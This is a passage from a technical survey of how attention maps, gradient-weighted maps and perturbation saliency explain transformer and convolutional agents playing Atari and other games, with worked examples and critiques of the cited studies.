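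CtrlFormer halves the number of patch tokens at two points in the network, so its attention matrices have different sizes and can't simply be multiplied together. The appendix calls a function to combine them but doesn't include its code, so readers can't tell how it handles the different sizes.

Mu and colleagues report that CtrlFormer's maps highlight objects and the relevant parts of the robot, while maps from a ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on photographs, include a lot of irrelevant background. Part of this difference may come from the code's "discard ratio" of 0.9, which in programs of this kind removes the weakest 90 per cent of the weights.

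They also compared maps before and after the agents learned a second task. CtrlFormer's maps for the old task, swinging up a pole, changed little, and its score only went from 846 to 842. The maps of DrQ, a convolutional agent, changed noticeably, and its score fell from 854 to 373. The agent whose maps changed more also lost more of its score, but a stable image encoder would produce stable maps even if the policy didn't use the highlighted regions.

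### A good player with disorganised maps

*Transformer in Transformer as Backbone for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) applied Grad-CAM to several Atari agents. Grad-CAM computes the gradient of a chosen output with respect to each channel in one layer of a network. It averages the gradient over each channel, weights the channels by these averages, adds them up and drops negative values. It doesn't follow information through earlier layers, so its maps are usually coarse.

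Their own agent uses one transformer for the patches of each frame and another for the sequence of frames. The "enhanced" version alternates between the two in every block, while the "vanilla" version runs one after the other. The table combines the average scores they report with their descriptions of the maps.

| Agent | Pong (maximum 21) | Space Invaders | Grad-CAM maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhanced Transformer in Transformer | 20.75 | 1,645 | mostly on objects |
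| Vanilla Transformer in Transformer | 9.60 | 752 | disorganised |
| Catformer | 19.98 | 1,427 | disorganised |
| NatureCNN, convolutional | 21.00 | 1,455 | mostly on objects |
| ResNet, convolutional | 21.00 | 1,700 | mostly on objects |

Catformer, which combines a ResNet with a transformer, played nearly perfect Pong despite its disorganised maps. Mao and colleagues conclude that maps are better used for explanation than as a sign of performance. But if a map shows no recognisable pattern for an agent that plays well, its value as an explanation is doubtful too. Either Catformer relies on cues that people don't recognise, or Grad-CAM fails to show what it relies on, perhaps because tokens deep in the network have mixed so much that their positions no longer match the screen. The maps alone don't show which is true.

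The evidence is also thin, because the figure shows only four frames, two nearly identical ones from each game. A map made for the chosen action may have to change a lot between similar frames, for example when a slight change in the ball's position flips the best action from up to down. So it isn't always a strength that the agent's maps barely change between such frames, though Mao and colleagues count it as one. They don't name the output the gradients start from, so it's unclear whether their maps are made for the chosen action.

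The paper also shows raw attention weights for the same agent in Pong. The weights are highest at the top of the screen, where the score is, and at the bottom, where the paper says the paddles and ball are. It treats both regions as important for the game, although the score display hardly matters for where to move the paddle. A gradient-weighted map of the same frame could show whether attention to the score affects the action, but the paper doesn't compare the two kinds of map frame by frame.

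### Two kinds of map for a CoinRun agent

In *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Pandev (2025) used both Grad-CAM and relevance propagation on five agents that play CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. One agent passes the screen through a convolutional encoder and then a transformer with 4 layers of 8 heads each. It trained for a million steps on ten levels, with an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states.

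Grad-CAM in this study uses the convolutional layers, which come before the transformer. Using them avoids the problem of mixed tokens, since each convolutional feature still belongs to a limited region of the screen. The gradients pass back through the attention layers, so the maps reflect those layers' effect, but they don't include the attention weights and can't show which head or layer brought the information to the action.

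Pandev made maps at five points in training, but the main text shows them only for two agents that don't use transformers. The transformer's maps are in the appendix, with no measurement of how well the two methods agree. The paper also doesn't explain how its relevance propagation handles attention and residual connections, where the plain rule fails.

Grad-CAM maps covered 35.2 per cent of the screen for the transformer agent, 37.6 per cent for the highest-ranked agent and 28.1 per cent for DQN, the lowest. Pandev treats broad coverage as a strength but also credits the transformer with the lowest attention spread of all the agents, which is hard to reconcile with broad coverage. Neither coverage nor spread shows whether the highlighted regions affect the agent's actions.

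### GMAR and Decision-Aware Attention Propagation

Two newer methods change rollout itself. Both come from the same team, which tested them only on image classifiers.

*GMAR* (Jo, Jang and Park, 2025) gives each head a single weight based on the size of its gradients, then runs rollout with the weighted heads. One version measures size as the sum of the absolute values of a head's gradients, and another uses the square root of the sum of their squares. Both divide each head's result by the total over all heads.

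In the Breakout example, head A has gradients of 2 and 0 and head B has 0 and −1, so the head weights are 2/3 and 1/3. The map becomes

- ball: 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.63
- score display: 0.1 × 2/3 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.37

GMAR thus gives the score display more than a third of the total, even though attention to it lowers the score of "left". GMAR uses the size of the gradients and discards their signs, so "left minus right" and "right minus left" always produce identical maps. As written, the algorithm also gives same-numbered heads the same weight in every layer, even though those heads are unrelated.

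Jo and colleagues tested GMAR on a large vision transformer trained to recognise 200 kinds of object in small photographs. The average drop is the percentage of its confidence that the classifier loses when given only the parts of the image that the map highlights. Insertion and deletion measure its confidence as pixels are added or removed in the order the map ranks them.

| Method | Average drop (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
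|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.61 | 10.75 | 10.09 |
| Rollout | 25.78 | 11.97 | 12.17 |
| GMAR, absolute values | 23.93 | 12.15 | 10.62 |
| GMAR, squares | 22.13 | 12.16 | 10.64 |

GMAR beats rollout on all three, though only slightly on insertion. But when the team tested both methods on other classifiers for a 2026 paper, GMAR did about as well as rollout on two of them and slightly worse on the largest.

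*Decision-Aware Attention Propagation for Vision Transformer Explainability* (Jo, Jang and Park, 2026) uses gradients to weight tokens instead of heads. It first computes a Grad-CAM map for the predicted class and rescales the patch values to run from 0 to 1. In every layer, it multiplies the attention each patch receives by that patch's value and rescales the rows to sum to one, then continues as in rollout. Routes through patches with low Grad-CAM values therefore contribute less to the final map.

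Jo and colleagues also measured class sensitivity, or how much a map changes between the predicted class and the runner-up. Their printed formula is 1 − ρ/2, where ρ is the rank correlation between the two maps. This would give 0.5 for identical maps, but they report 0.000 for rollout, which produces the same map for every class. The results fit (1 − ρ)/2, which runs from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for reversed ones. The table covers three sizes of vision transformer, each tested on 800 ImageNet photographs. "Chefer" is the 2020 method with relevance propagation.

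| Method | Insertion, tiny | Insertion, base | Insertion, large | Sensitivity, tiny | Sensitivity, base | Sensitivity, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.533 | 0.654 | 0.694 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| GMAR | 0.531 | 0.653 | 0.686 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Chefer | 0.542 | 0.703 | 0.632 | 0.097 | 0.027 | 0.092 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.494 | 0.748 | 0.795 | 0.395 | 0.262 | 0.355 |
| Decision-Aware Attention Propagation | 0.510 | 0.755 | 0.798 | 0.386 | 0.259 | 0.355 |

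Chefer's method is designed to be class-specific, so its low sensitivity is surprising. A sensitivity of 0.027 corresponds to a rank correlation of about 0.95 between the maps for the two classes. The method's insertion score on the large network is also worse than plain rollout's, although Chefer and colleagues reported a clear advantage over existing methods in their own tests.

Decision-Aware Attention Propagation scores almost the same as Grad-CAM on the two larger networks, which suggests that most of its benefit comes from the Grad-CAM map it uses. The paper's own comparison on the base network supports this, since multiplying an ordinary rollout map by the Grad-CAM values at the end gave a sensitivity of 0.252, against 0.259 for the full method. On the tiny network, which is probably closest in size to many Atari agents, both Grad-CAM and the full method had lower insertion scores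 than rollout.

Class sensitivity is harder to interpret when the classes are actions. A dog and a cat usually occupy different parts of a photo, so their maps should differ. In Breakout, "left" and "right" both depend on the ball and the paddle, so a correct pair of maps might highlight exactly the same patches with opposite signs. A method that drops the signs could then only produce two identical maps or leave one blank. A random map for each action would score about 0.5 for sensitivity, higher than any method in the table.

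A simple way to check that a map is tied to a particular action is to swap the policy's final weights for "left" and "right". The "left" output then computes the old "right" logit, and vice versa, so the maps for the two actions should also swap. CtrlFormer's sum over all outputs would fail this check because swapping two terms doesn't change a sum.

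## How should attention over past frames, actions and returns be read?

In a policy with memory, the output token's row also includes attention to earlier steps. In a decision transformer, the row covers the returns-to-go, states and actions of many such steps, so researchers usually draw it as a timeline. A timeline needs more careful reading than a heat map of the screen because some types of token outnumber others and a causal mask biases attention toward old tokens.

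### Adding up the weights by step and by type

The simplest way to organise such a row is a grid with one line per time step and one column per type of token. Suppose a decision transformer with a window of three steps is about to act. Its latest state token can attend to eight tokens, since the current action doesn't exist yet. One head might give these weights:

| | Return-to-go | State | Action | Total |
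|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps ago | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| One step ago | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Now | 0.04 | 0.36 | none | 0.40 |
| Total | 0.08 | 0.66 | 0.26 | 1.00 |

Each total needs comparing with its even share, the amount the group would get if the head attended equally to all tokens. Two of the eight tokens here are actions, so their even share is 0.25, and their total of 0.26 is almost exactly that. They get more than three times as much attention as the returns, which are far below their even share of 0.375.

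A token type's even share is the weight it would get if attention were spread equally over all tokens, and it differs a lot between agents. When Lee and colleagues' Atari agent picks an action, 144 of the 154 tokens it can attend to are image patches, so their even share is 94 per cent. If the four return tokens together got 8 per cent, that would be three times their even share, although it would look negligible in a bar chart.

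### A small total on the return can hide a large effect

The return-to-go clearly mattered in Chen and colleagues' experiments. They varied the target over a wide range and found that the returns the agents achieved followed it closely, almost perfectly in Pong. They also trained the same network without returns. On a scale where a professional gamer scores 100, its average fell from 267.5 to 138.9 in Breakout and from 106.1 to 85.2 in Pong, though it rose slightly in Qbert. (The Breakout scores varied widely over only three runs.)

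Return tokens can affect the output even when they receive little attention. In the example, if the returns' transformed vectors were ten times as long as the states', the returns would contribute more with a weight of 0.08 than the states would with a weight of 0.66.

The network can also copy the target into another token. Each return-to-go comes immediately before its state, so a head in layer 1 can copy it into the state's token. In the maps of later layers, attention to the target will then appear as attention to the state.

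The return tokens are also redundant, because they all hold the same number during a stretch of play without rewards. Changing one may therefore have little effect even if the target return matters a lot. A fair test has to change them all together, as Chen and colleagues did by changing the target at the start.

Attention to past actions is hard to interpret for a different reason. When Chen and colleagues trained agents with a window of only one step, the score fell from 106.1 to 2.5 in Pong and from 267.5 to 73.9 in Breakout. This is surprising, because each state already stacks several frames to show movement. They hypothesize that the training games come from players of mixed quality, and that the history helps the network identify which kind of player's game it is continuing. If so, high attention on an action from ten steps ago may mean that the action was typical of a good player,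 rather than that anything important happened then.

### How a causal mask favours the oldest tokens

Attention rollout has a further problem with histories. Take three tokens under a causal mask, and let each attend equally to every token it is permitted to see. The oldest token sees only itself, the middle one sees two tokens and the latest sees all three. With rollout's usual half for the residual connection, the latest token's row is

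| Layers | Oldest token | Middle token | Latest token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

After four layers, the oldest token has more than half of the total attention, even though no layer gives it extra weight. At every layer, part of the middle and latest tokens' share moves to older tokens. The oldest token keeps all the attention it receives because there is no older token for it to move to.

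The effect is large in models of realistic size. Chen and colleagues' Atari agent has 6 layers, and with a 30-step window it has 89 tokens when it acts. Even attention would give the three tokens of the oldest step about 34 per cent of the rollout and the two tokens of the current step less than 2 per cent. The oldest token is a return-to-go, so the totals by type are skewed too. Returns would get about 42 per cent, states 32 and actions 26, although each type makes up about a third of the tokens.

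Part of this comes from assuming that tokens keep half their content at each layer. If they kept 80 per cent, roughly what Kobayashi and colleagues measured in BERT, the oldest of the three tokens would have a share of 0.25 after four layers instead of 0.56.

*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this result for networks with one head per layer and no residual connection. As layers are added, the product of the attention matrices converges on the first token, whatever the tokens contain. Limiting each token to a sliding window of recent ones slows the convergence but doesn't prevent it. If the first few tokens can all attend to one another, the weight ends up spread over that group. In Lee and colleagues' agent, the 36 patches of the oldest frame form such a group, so rollout would probably brighten the whole frame.

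Rollout only partly explains the bias. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes information flow in causal networks as favouring earlier positions. The last token, which alone produces the next output, is most affected by having to compress so much into one vector. Information from an old token may therefore really have spread through the network. But this would happen in every game, so a bright oldest token in the map is not evidence about a particular decision.

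Single attention maps can have a similar bias. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that in a causal language model, the first token got the largest weight in 53 per cent of combinations of head and attending token. It is the only token that every other token can attend to, which makes it a convenient attention sink. When the researchers trained a GPT-2 model without the causal mask on the first ten tokens, the fifth token became dominant instead.

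Many agents drop the oldest step from their window whenever they add a new one, so a bright bar that reflects the memory of an event should move back with that event, one step at a time. A bar that stays at the far edge of the timeline as play continues is probably a sink or a product of the mask.

### Correcting for the mask

Researchers have proposed few corrections. Abnar and Zuidema recommend normalising by the "receptive field of attention" before applying rollout or flow to a causal model, but they give no formula and tested only models without a causal mask.

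One way to follow their advice is to divide each token's rollout value by the value that even attention would produce under the same mask. Suppose a trained four-layer network gives the three tokens, from oldest to newest, values of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15, where even attention would give about 0.56, 0.24 and 0.20. The ratios are about 0.89, 1.47 and 0.76, so the middle token ranks highest after the correction, although the oldest ranked highest before it.

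These ratios become unstable when the expected share is tiny. In the 89-token example, evenly spread attention gives the current return-to-go only about 0.1 per cent, so a trained network that gives it 1 per cent would have a ratio of about ten. The ratios are therefore best shown beside the original values.

### AtMan's test of rollout on generative models

The most direct test of rollout under a causal mask comes from models that generate text. In *ATMAN*, Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) compared rollout with their own perturbation method, AtMan. AtMan weakens the attention scores for one token, or for a group of similar tokens, in every layer and records how much less probable the target answer becomes.

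To adapt rollout, they appended the target answer to the prompt and summed only the attention from the answer's positions. For text, they asked GPT-J, a language model, questions about a paragraph and checked whether the map marked the part containing the answer. For images, they used MAGMA, which places image patches before the text, and compared its maps with hand-labelled outlines of objects.

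| Test | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | Rollout | 43.6 | 1.3 |
| Images | AtMan | 65.5 | 13.7 |
| Text | Rollout | 23.1 | 53.4 |
| Text | AtMan | 73.7 | 93.4 |

(The main results give AtMan's recall on images as 15.7, so one of the two figures must be wrong or come from a different run.)

Precision here is the share of the map's total brightness that falls on the labelled object. The objects covered 56 per cent of the image on average, so a uniform map would score about 56 per cent. Rollout scored lower than that, and AtMan scored only moderately higher.

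Recall is the average brightness on the object, relative to the brightest patch anywhere in the image. Rollout's recall of 1.3 therefore means almost the whole object was dark compared with a few very bright patches elsewhere. These were probably the last two patches, where Deiseroth and colleagues saw large artefacts in the rollout maps. Removing the last patch improved the scores but left that part of the image unexplained.

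They suggest that the causal mask may be the cause. Under this mask, only the last patches can gather information from the entire image, so the text that follows may attend mainly to them, much as it would to a summary. If attention were even, the mask would favour the first patches instead. Dividing by even attention would make this artefact worse, because late tokens have small expected shares.

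Lee and colleagues' agent should be less prone to this within a frame, but an agent that reads patches under a strict mask could have the same problem. The bottom-right corner of every map would then be bright.

### The key, the door and the beacon

The best-known plot of attention over time comes from Key-to-Door, a grid game with three rooms. The agent can pick up a key in the first room, then crosses an empty room and reaches a door, where it gets a reward only if it took the key. Chen and colleagues changed their network to predict returns as well as actions, so that it also served as a critic, a network that estimates how well a game is going. Its estimate of success changed during the game, and its attention peaked near the moments when the agent picked up the key and reached the door.

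The critic has to remember the key because the final room looks the same with or without it, so the attention peak at the key is easier to believe than most Atari maps. But the figure shows only one successful episode and overlays the attention from all its time steps. Because each step can't attend to later events, early events can receive attention from more steps and so look more important. This could exaggerate the peak at the key, though it can't explain the one at the door.

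The map also relates to predicting success rather than choosing moves. A policy can walk to the door even without the key, because trying carries no penalty. Copying only the successful games, without returns, worked about as well as the Decision Transformer (95.1 against 94.6 per cent success with 10,000 random games). Good play in this game is therefore not evidence that a policy attends back to the key.

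Esslinger, Platt and Amato (2022), in *Deep Transformer Q-Networks for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, studied a game in which the policy has to remember. Their agent sees only a 2 × 3 patch of a grid world. It must find a coloured beacon and then go to the flag of the same colour, and the beacon is often out of sight when it reaches the flag. The network's tokens are its last 50 observations, and it estimates the return for each action from the latest token.

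In one episode, all observations after the green beacon attend strongly to it. Near the end of another episode, on a smaller grid, the agent needs the blue flag but sees only the green one. It attends to the observation of the blue beacon and to its first observation, which showed where both flags were, and then backs away towards the blue flag.

An agent without memory succeeded in at most half of the episodes on every task, so information about the beacon's colour has to reach the decision. Some heads in Atari agents attend a fixed number of steps back, but such a head couldn't keep attending to the beacon as more steps pass.

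But a head that always attends most to one position in the window could produce the same line across the map. Esslinger and colleagues' agent could do this because it learns a separate encoding for each position. A version without position encodings did at least as well on this task (85.5 per cent success against 75.2, with wide error margins), so the task doesn't require this shortcut. Comparing maps from episodes in which the beacon appears at different times would show whether the agent uses it.

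The published maps may also make the pattern look cleaner than it is. Two of the three omit all weights below 0.2. The window holds 50 observations, so equal weights would be 0.02 each, and an observation could get almost ten times that without appearing on the map. The paper also doesn't explain how the 16 heads are combined.

### One token for each key press

In many 3D games, a player presses several keys at once, and a standard decision transformer packs them into one action token. Attention to that token can't show whether the network used a turn or a shot. *Multi-State-Action Tokenisation in Decision Transformers for Multi-Discrete Action Spaces* (Moodley, Thambi and colleagues, 2024) introduces M-SAT, which gives each part of the action its own token. The paper tests M-SAT in ViZDoom, a research version of the shooter Doom. Each step has four action tokens in a corridor full of enemies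 (turning, moving, strafing and attacking) and two in a maze.

Some heads reportedly link attacks to earlier attack tokens. When the agent turns a corner, several heads in layer 6 attend to an earlier set of turning actions. M-SAT played better than the standard design and scored 0.964 out of 1 in the maze.

However, each action token also contains the image from its step, because M-SAT joins the two before attention starts. A bright "attack" token might mean that the network used the earlier key press or the enemy on the screen at that step. Moodley and colleagues also trained a version with pure action tokens, whose maps would be easier to interpret, but it scored only 0.747 in the maze and 12.28 in the corridor, against 14.88 for M-SAT.

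M-SAT gives past key presses separate tokens, but it still computes all parts of the next action from the latest state token. The decisions to turn and to shoot therefore share one row of the attention map, and separating them requires gradients or a similar method. The extra tokens also change how much attention each token type would get if attention were spread evenly, since four of the six tokens per step in the corridor are actions.

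### Markov heads

Some decision transformers start from a language model's weights and then train on recorded games. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Unveiling Markov Heads in Pretrained Language Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that certain heads in these agents attend mostly to the latest token because of what they learned from text.

Their definition uses the head's weights and not its attention maps. A head computes the score between tokens with vectors x and y as xAyᵀ (before scaling), where A is the product of its query matrix and the transpose of its key matrix. Zhao and colleagues call it a Markov head if

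- all diagonal entries of A are positive, and
- the average size of the diagonal entries is more than r times that of the others, with r set to 8.

If the token vectors are random and independent, with entries averaging zero, a token's expected score with any other token is zero. Its expected score with itself is proportional to the sum of A's diagonal, which is positive. Each token therefore attends mainly to itself. When the agent acts, the output token is the latest state, so "attending to the latest token" means the state attends to itself.

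Zhao and colleagues chose r so that the latest token would get at least half of the weight. But their derivation only works if the other entries of A average about 1 in size, and they report an average of about 0.01, so the value of 8 is best treated as a working threshold. Real game states also aren't independent, and a head that favours similar vectors may also attend to the previous few states if they look almost the same as the latest one.

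In GPT-2, three of the twelve heads in the first layer met the definition before and after training on the games. Zhao and colleagues offer a proof that training preserves Markov heads, but it covers a limited number of steps and assumes that small gradients mean small changes. They trained with Adam, which rescales its steps so that their size depends little on the gradient's. The direct check of the heads is therefore more convincing than the proof.

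The agents were tested on two kinds of task. In Hopper and Walker2d, a simulated robot has to move forward without falling, and recent states are usually enough to choose the next action. In PointMaze, the agent has to move a ball to a goal without observing the walls, so it has to work out the layout from the ball's past movements.

| Agent | Hopper (score) | Walker2d (score) | Medium maze (steps) | Large maze (steps) |
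|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained from scratch | 67.4 | 74.3 | 158.7 | 195.3 |
| Started from GPT-2 | 77.9 | 77.1 | 188.0 | 257.3 |
| GPT-2 with adjustable heads | 77.4 | 79.9 | 146.3 | 203.0 |
| The same, Markov heads penalised | 70.8 | 73.3 | not tested | not tested |

Higher scores and fewer steps are better. The robot results use the "medium" set of recorded games, and all averages come from three runs. Starting from GPT-2 helped the robots but made the ball slower.

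The adjustable version learns how much weight to give each head's output. With a window of 50 steps, it gave the three Markov heads a combined weight of 0.44 for Hopper and 0.17 in the large maze. An equal split would be 0.25. When Zhao and colleagues penalised the use of these heads, the robots lost most or all of the benefit of pretraining. Zeroing a Markov head's output also changed the chosen action more than zeroing the output of most other heads.

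Strong attention to the latest state in such an agent may therefore be a pattern left over from predicting text, and it may just happen to suit the task. Not all language models have this pattern. GPT-J learned to predict the next word in the same way as GPT-2 but has no Markov heads, and an agent that started from it scored 71.6 in Hopper. Checking the heads before training on the game would show which patterns the agent inherited from the language model.

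### Memory from before the window

An accurate attention timeline can omit the most important moment if that moment came before the window begins. Many transformers cache the key and value vectors of past tokens because recomputing them at each step would be slow. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that this works under a causal mask because past tokens can't attend to new ones, so their keys and values never change and the network can reuse them.

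But cached vectors can hold information from frames that have left the attention window. Suppose an agent attends to its last 40 frames, sees a key at step 70 and reaches a locked door at step 130, when its window covers steps 91 to 130. The token for step 100 attended to the key frame while it was still in the window, and its cached vectors in the later layers may hold that information. The decision at step 130 can then depend on the key, while the map shows a bright bar at step 100, where nothing of interest happened.

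Each additional layer can extend this relay by almost another window. With four layers, information could travel about 156 frames back, although the map shows only 40. Wu and colleagues' result for sliding windows depends on the same kind of relay.

A memory token, like the one in the Atari agent from *Learning to Play Atari in a World of Tokens*, has the same effect more visibly. The map can show how much attention the memory gets, but not which past frames the memory came from.

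Chen and colleagues' agent uses only its last 30 steps, but these contain a little information about what came before. The return-to-go is the original target minus every reward since the game began, so it reveals the score so far. The time-step encoding shows how long the game has lasted.

To see whether older events matter, one can clear the cache, recompute the current window from its frames alone and compare the action scores. If the scores change, something from before the window affected the decision. To find out what it was, one has to save the attention matrices from earlier steps and trace back through them, or change the older frames and replay the game from there.

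## What does perturbation-based saliency measure in a game-playing agent?

Perturbation-based saliency measures how much a policy's output changes when a program alters one small region of a frame and runs the policy again. The program repeats this for every part of the frame. The method needs only the agent's inputs and outputs, so it works on any architecture, including transformers. This makes it an obvious standard for checking attention maps, but its results depend on how the program alters each region and which output it records.

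### Blur one spot, then run the policy again

*Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) introduced a version of perturbation-based saliency that became popular for Atari agents. The agents in the paper output both a policy and a value, and the method produces a separate saliency map for each.

1. Make a blurred copy of the current frame, using a Gaussian blur with a width of 3 pixels.
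2. Mix the copy into the original around one point. The mask M is close to 1 at that point and fades with distance, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The altered frame is I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + (blurred I) ⊙ M.
3. Run the network on I′ and compare its logits z′ and value V′ with the original z and V:

   S(policy) = ½ Σₐ (zₐ − z′ₐ)²  and  S(value) = ½ (V − V′)²

4. Repeat at every fifth pixel in both directions, then enlarge the grid of scores to the size of the screen.

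On their 80 × 80 screen, this takes 256 extra runs of the network per frame.

Suppose a Breakout agent has logits of 2, 1 and 0.5 for "left", "stay" and "right", and a value of 3. Blurring the ball changes the logits to 1, 1 and 1.5 and the value to 2.4. The policy score is ½ × (1² + 0² + 1²) = 1, and the value score is ½ × 0.6² = 0.18. Squaring removes the sign, so the policy score would also be 1 if the blur had raised "left" by 1 and lowered "right" by 1.

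Greydanus and colleagues chose a blur because a grey square adds edges and colour. They also wanted to avoid plain pixel gradients, which can point towards changes that make no sense as pictures.

Their best evidence for the method comes from agents they had deliberately given a weakness. They trained agents to copy an expert's moves from frames with a few extra pixels at the top. For some agents, these pixels encoded the expert's most probable action, while for control agents they were random. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart by watching them play. The maps clearly separated them in all three games, although bright dots in a fixed place are an easy case for the method. When 31 students watched one agent of each kind play Breakout, 15 thought the one with useful hints had the more robust strategy and 11 chose the control. After seeing the maps, 8 chose the agent with useful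 hints and 18 chose the control.

In Pong, the saliency map of a strong agent was bright on its own paddle and almost dark on the ball as the ball approached. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent exploits the game's predictability. This claim is harder to accept because the agent has a recurrent memory and the method blurs only the latest frame, so the agent may still have the ball's position from earlier frames. Blurring the ball in several successive frames would help distinguish an agent that ignores the ball from one that remembers it.

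### SARFA and object masking

The half-squared change counts all the actions, even when the probabilities stay the same. SARFA, a method from Puri and colleagues (2020), tries to keep only the effect on one chosen action. As Huber, Limmer and André (2022), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, describe it, SARFA first turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. It then computes

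Δp = P(a) − P′(a),  K = 1 / (1 + KL),  S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

P(a) and P′(a) are the probabilities of the chosen action before and after the change. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much the change alters the relative probabilities of the other actions. S is the harmonic mean of K and Δp, so S is high only if both K and Δp are high.

In the Breakout example, "left" starts with a probability of 0.63. The table adds two more spots to the same frame.

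| Blurred spot | New logits (left, stay, right) | Half-squared change | New probability of "left" | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 1, 1, 1.5 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Score display | 3, 2, 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Bricks on the right | 2, 0.5, 1 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0 |

The score display is the brightest spot in the policy saliency map of Greydanus and colleagues, even though blurring it raises every logit by 1 and so has no effect on the move. Blurring the bricks only swaps the logits of the two actions that the agent rejected. SARFA leaves both regions out of its map because neither blur affects the agent's choice.

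SARFA's maps, like gradient-weighted maps, depend on the scale of an agent's estimated returns. Two actions with Q-values of 50 and 48 get probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, but dividing all rewards by ten changes these to 0.55 and 0.45.

Object masking alters whole objects instead of spots. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) describes a version by Iyer and colleagues (2018) in which a program finds objects by matching them to templates, hides one at a time and records the change in the Q-values. The resulting map never splits a paddle in half, but it can't show the effect of a cue without a template, such as the planted pixels.

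### Choices that alter the map

Blurring an area of uniform color leaves it unchanged, so empty space away from any edge always gets a score of zero. Painting black over a black background also changes nothing. Neither method can therefore show that an agent uses a gap it could move into.

A blur also removes more of a small object than of a large one. With the settings of Greydanus and colleagues, a ball two pixels wide on a black background keeps only about a tenth of its brightness when the mask is centred on it, while a wide row of bricks mostly gets softer edges. The ball may therefore look more important partly because the blur almost deletes it.

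The size of the altered region also affects how faithful the map is, meaning how well it ranks pixels by their actual effect. Huber and colleagues rated different settings with a combined faithfulness score. For black squares, the score fell from 6.76 at 1 pixel wide to 2.33 at 2 pixels and −0.06 at 4, while the time per map fell from 10.9 seconds to 2.8 and 0.7. Blurred circles showed no steady trend, with scores of 3.08 at a radius of 2, −3.94 at 7 and 0.68 at 9.

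Changing one spot at a time misses information that the agent can get from several places. Many agents receive a stack of four frames, in which a fast ball appears at four different positions. A small patch hides only one of them, and the network may produce much the same output from the other three.

Saliency maps can differ greatly depending on which of the agent's outputs is used to compute them. In Breakout, the policy maps of Greydanus and colleagues came to emphasise the ball and paddle during training, while the value maps came to emphasise the corner where the agent tunnels through the bricks. If an agent outputs only Q-values, its saliency maps mix policy and value information.

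All these methods also give the agent images that the game could never produce. Atrey and colleagues warn that the network's output may not be well defined for such inputs. In an extreme case, Huber and colleagues' agents sometimes gave a completely altered screen a higher value than the real one. A large change in output can therefore mean that the region matters, or only that the altered frame is unlike those the network was trained on.

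### Five methods on four Atari games

Huber and colleagues compared five methods on DQN agents, which are convolutional networks that estimate Q-values. They used 1,000 frames each from Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders. Besides SARFA and the blur of Greydanus and colleagues, they tested

- occlusion, which covers one square at a time
- RISE, which hides many random areas at once and averages the random masks, weighted by the resulting Q-values
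- LIME, which splits the frame into segments, hides random combinations of them and fits a simple linear model to the results

They first tested whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the network's weights with random ones, one layer at a time starting from the output layer, and compared the new maps with the original. Most methods passed, but the blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues changed relatively little when the output layer was random. This is a serious fault because that layer turns the network's features into action scores.

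The formula suggests why this happens. If blurring changes the last hidden layer by a vector d, and W holds the output weights, the score is ½‖Wd‖². With random weights, the score is on average proportional to ‖d‖², so the map still marks the spots where blurring changes the hidden layer most. Huber and colleagues found that scoring only the chosen action made the maps depend much more on the output layer, while replacing the blur with black made little difference.

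Huber and colleagues tested faithfulness by insertion, which Jo and colleagues also used on image classifiers. The test starts with a screen of black or random noise and restores 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2 per cent of the frame. The score is the area under the curve of the agent's output, and higher is better. Huber and colleagues calculated separate scores for the Q-value, divided by its value for the full frame, and for the chosen action's advantage. The table shows the results for the black starting screen. LIME's results are for one of three ways of splitting the frame.

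| Method | Pac-Man, Q | Pac-Man, advantage | Breakout, Q | Breakout, advantage | Frostbite, Q | Frostbite, advantage | Space Invaders, Q | Space Invaders, advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, black | 3.08 | 1.23 | 3.16 | 0.02 | 5.65 | 0.59 | 1.01 | 0.28 |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 0.66 | 0.15 | 3.04 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.26 |
| SARFA, black | 0.83 | 1.70 | 1.97 | 0.53 | 1.53 | 1.22 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
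| RISE | 1.01 | 0.21 | 3.39 | 0.29 | 2.40 | 0.25 | 0.89 | 0.21 |
| LIME | 2.47 | 0.67 | 6.12 | 0.71 | 3.25 | 0.26 | 1.11 | 0.29 |
| Random ranking | 0.53 | 0.06 | 2.13 | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

Occlusion does well on the Q-value and SARFA does well on the advantage, except in Breakout, where LIME does best on both. Huber and colleagues found that the other methods often marked the score display in Pac-Man, but none of the SARFA maps they examined did. The score gives some indication of how well the game is going but isn't needed to choose a move, so leaving it unmarked fits SARFA's aim.

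Greydanus and colleagues' method beat a random ranking in every column when the test used black, though sometimes only narrowly. It did worse than a random ranking in five of the eight comparisons when the test used noise instead.

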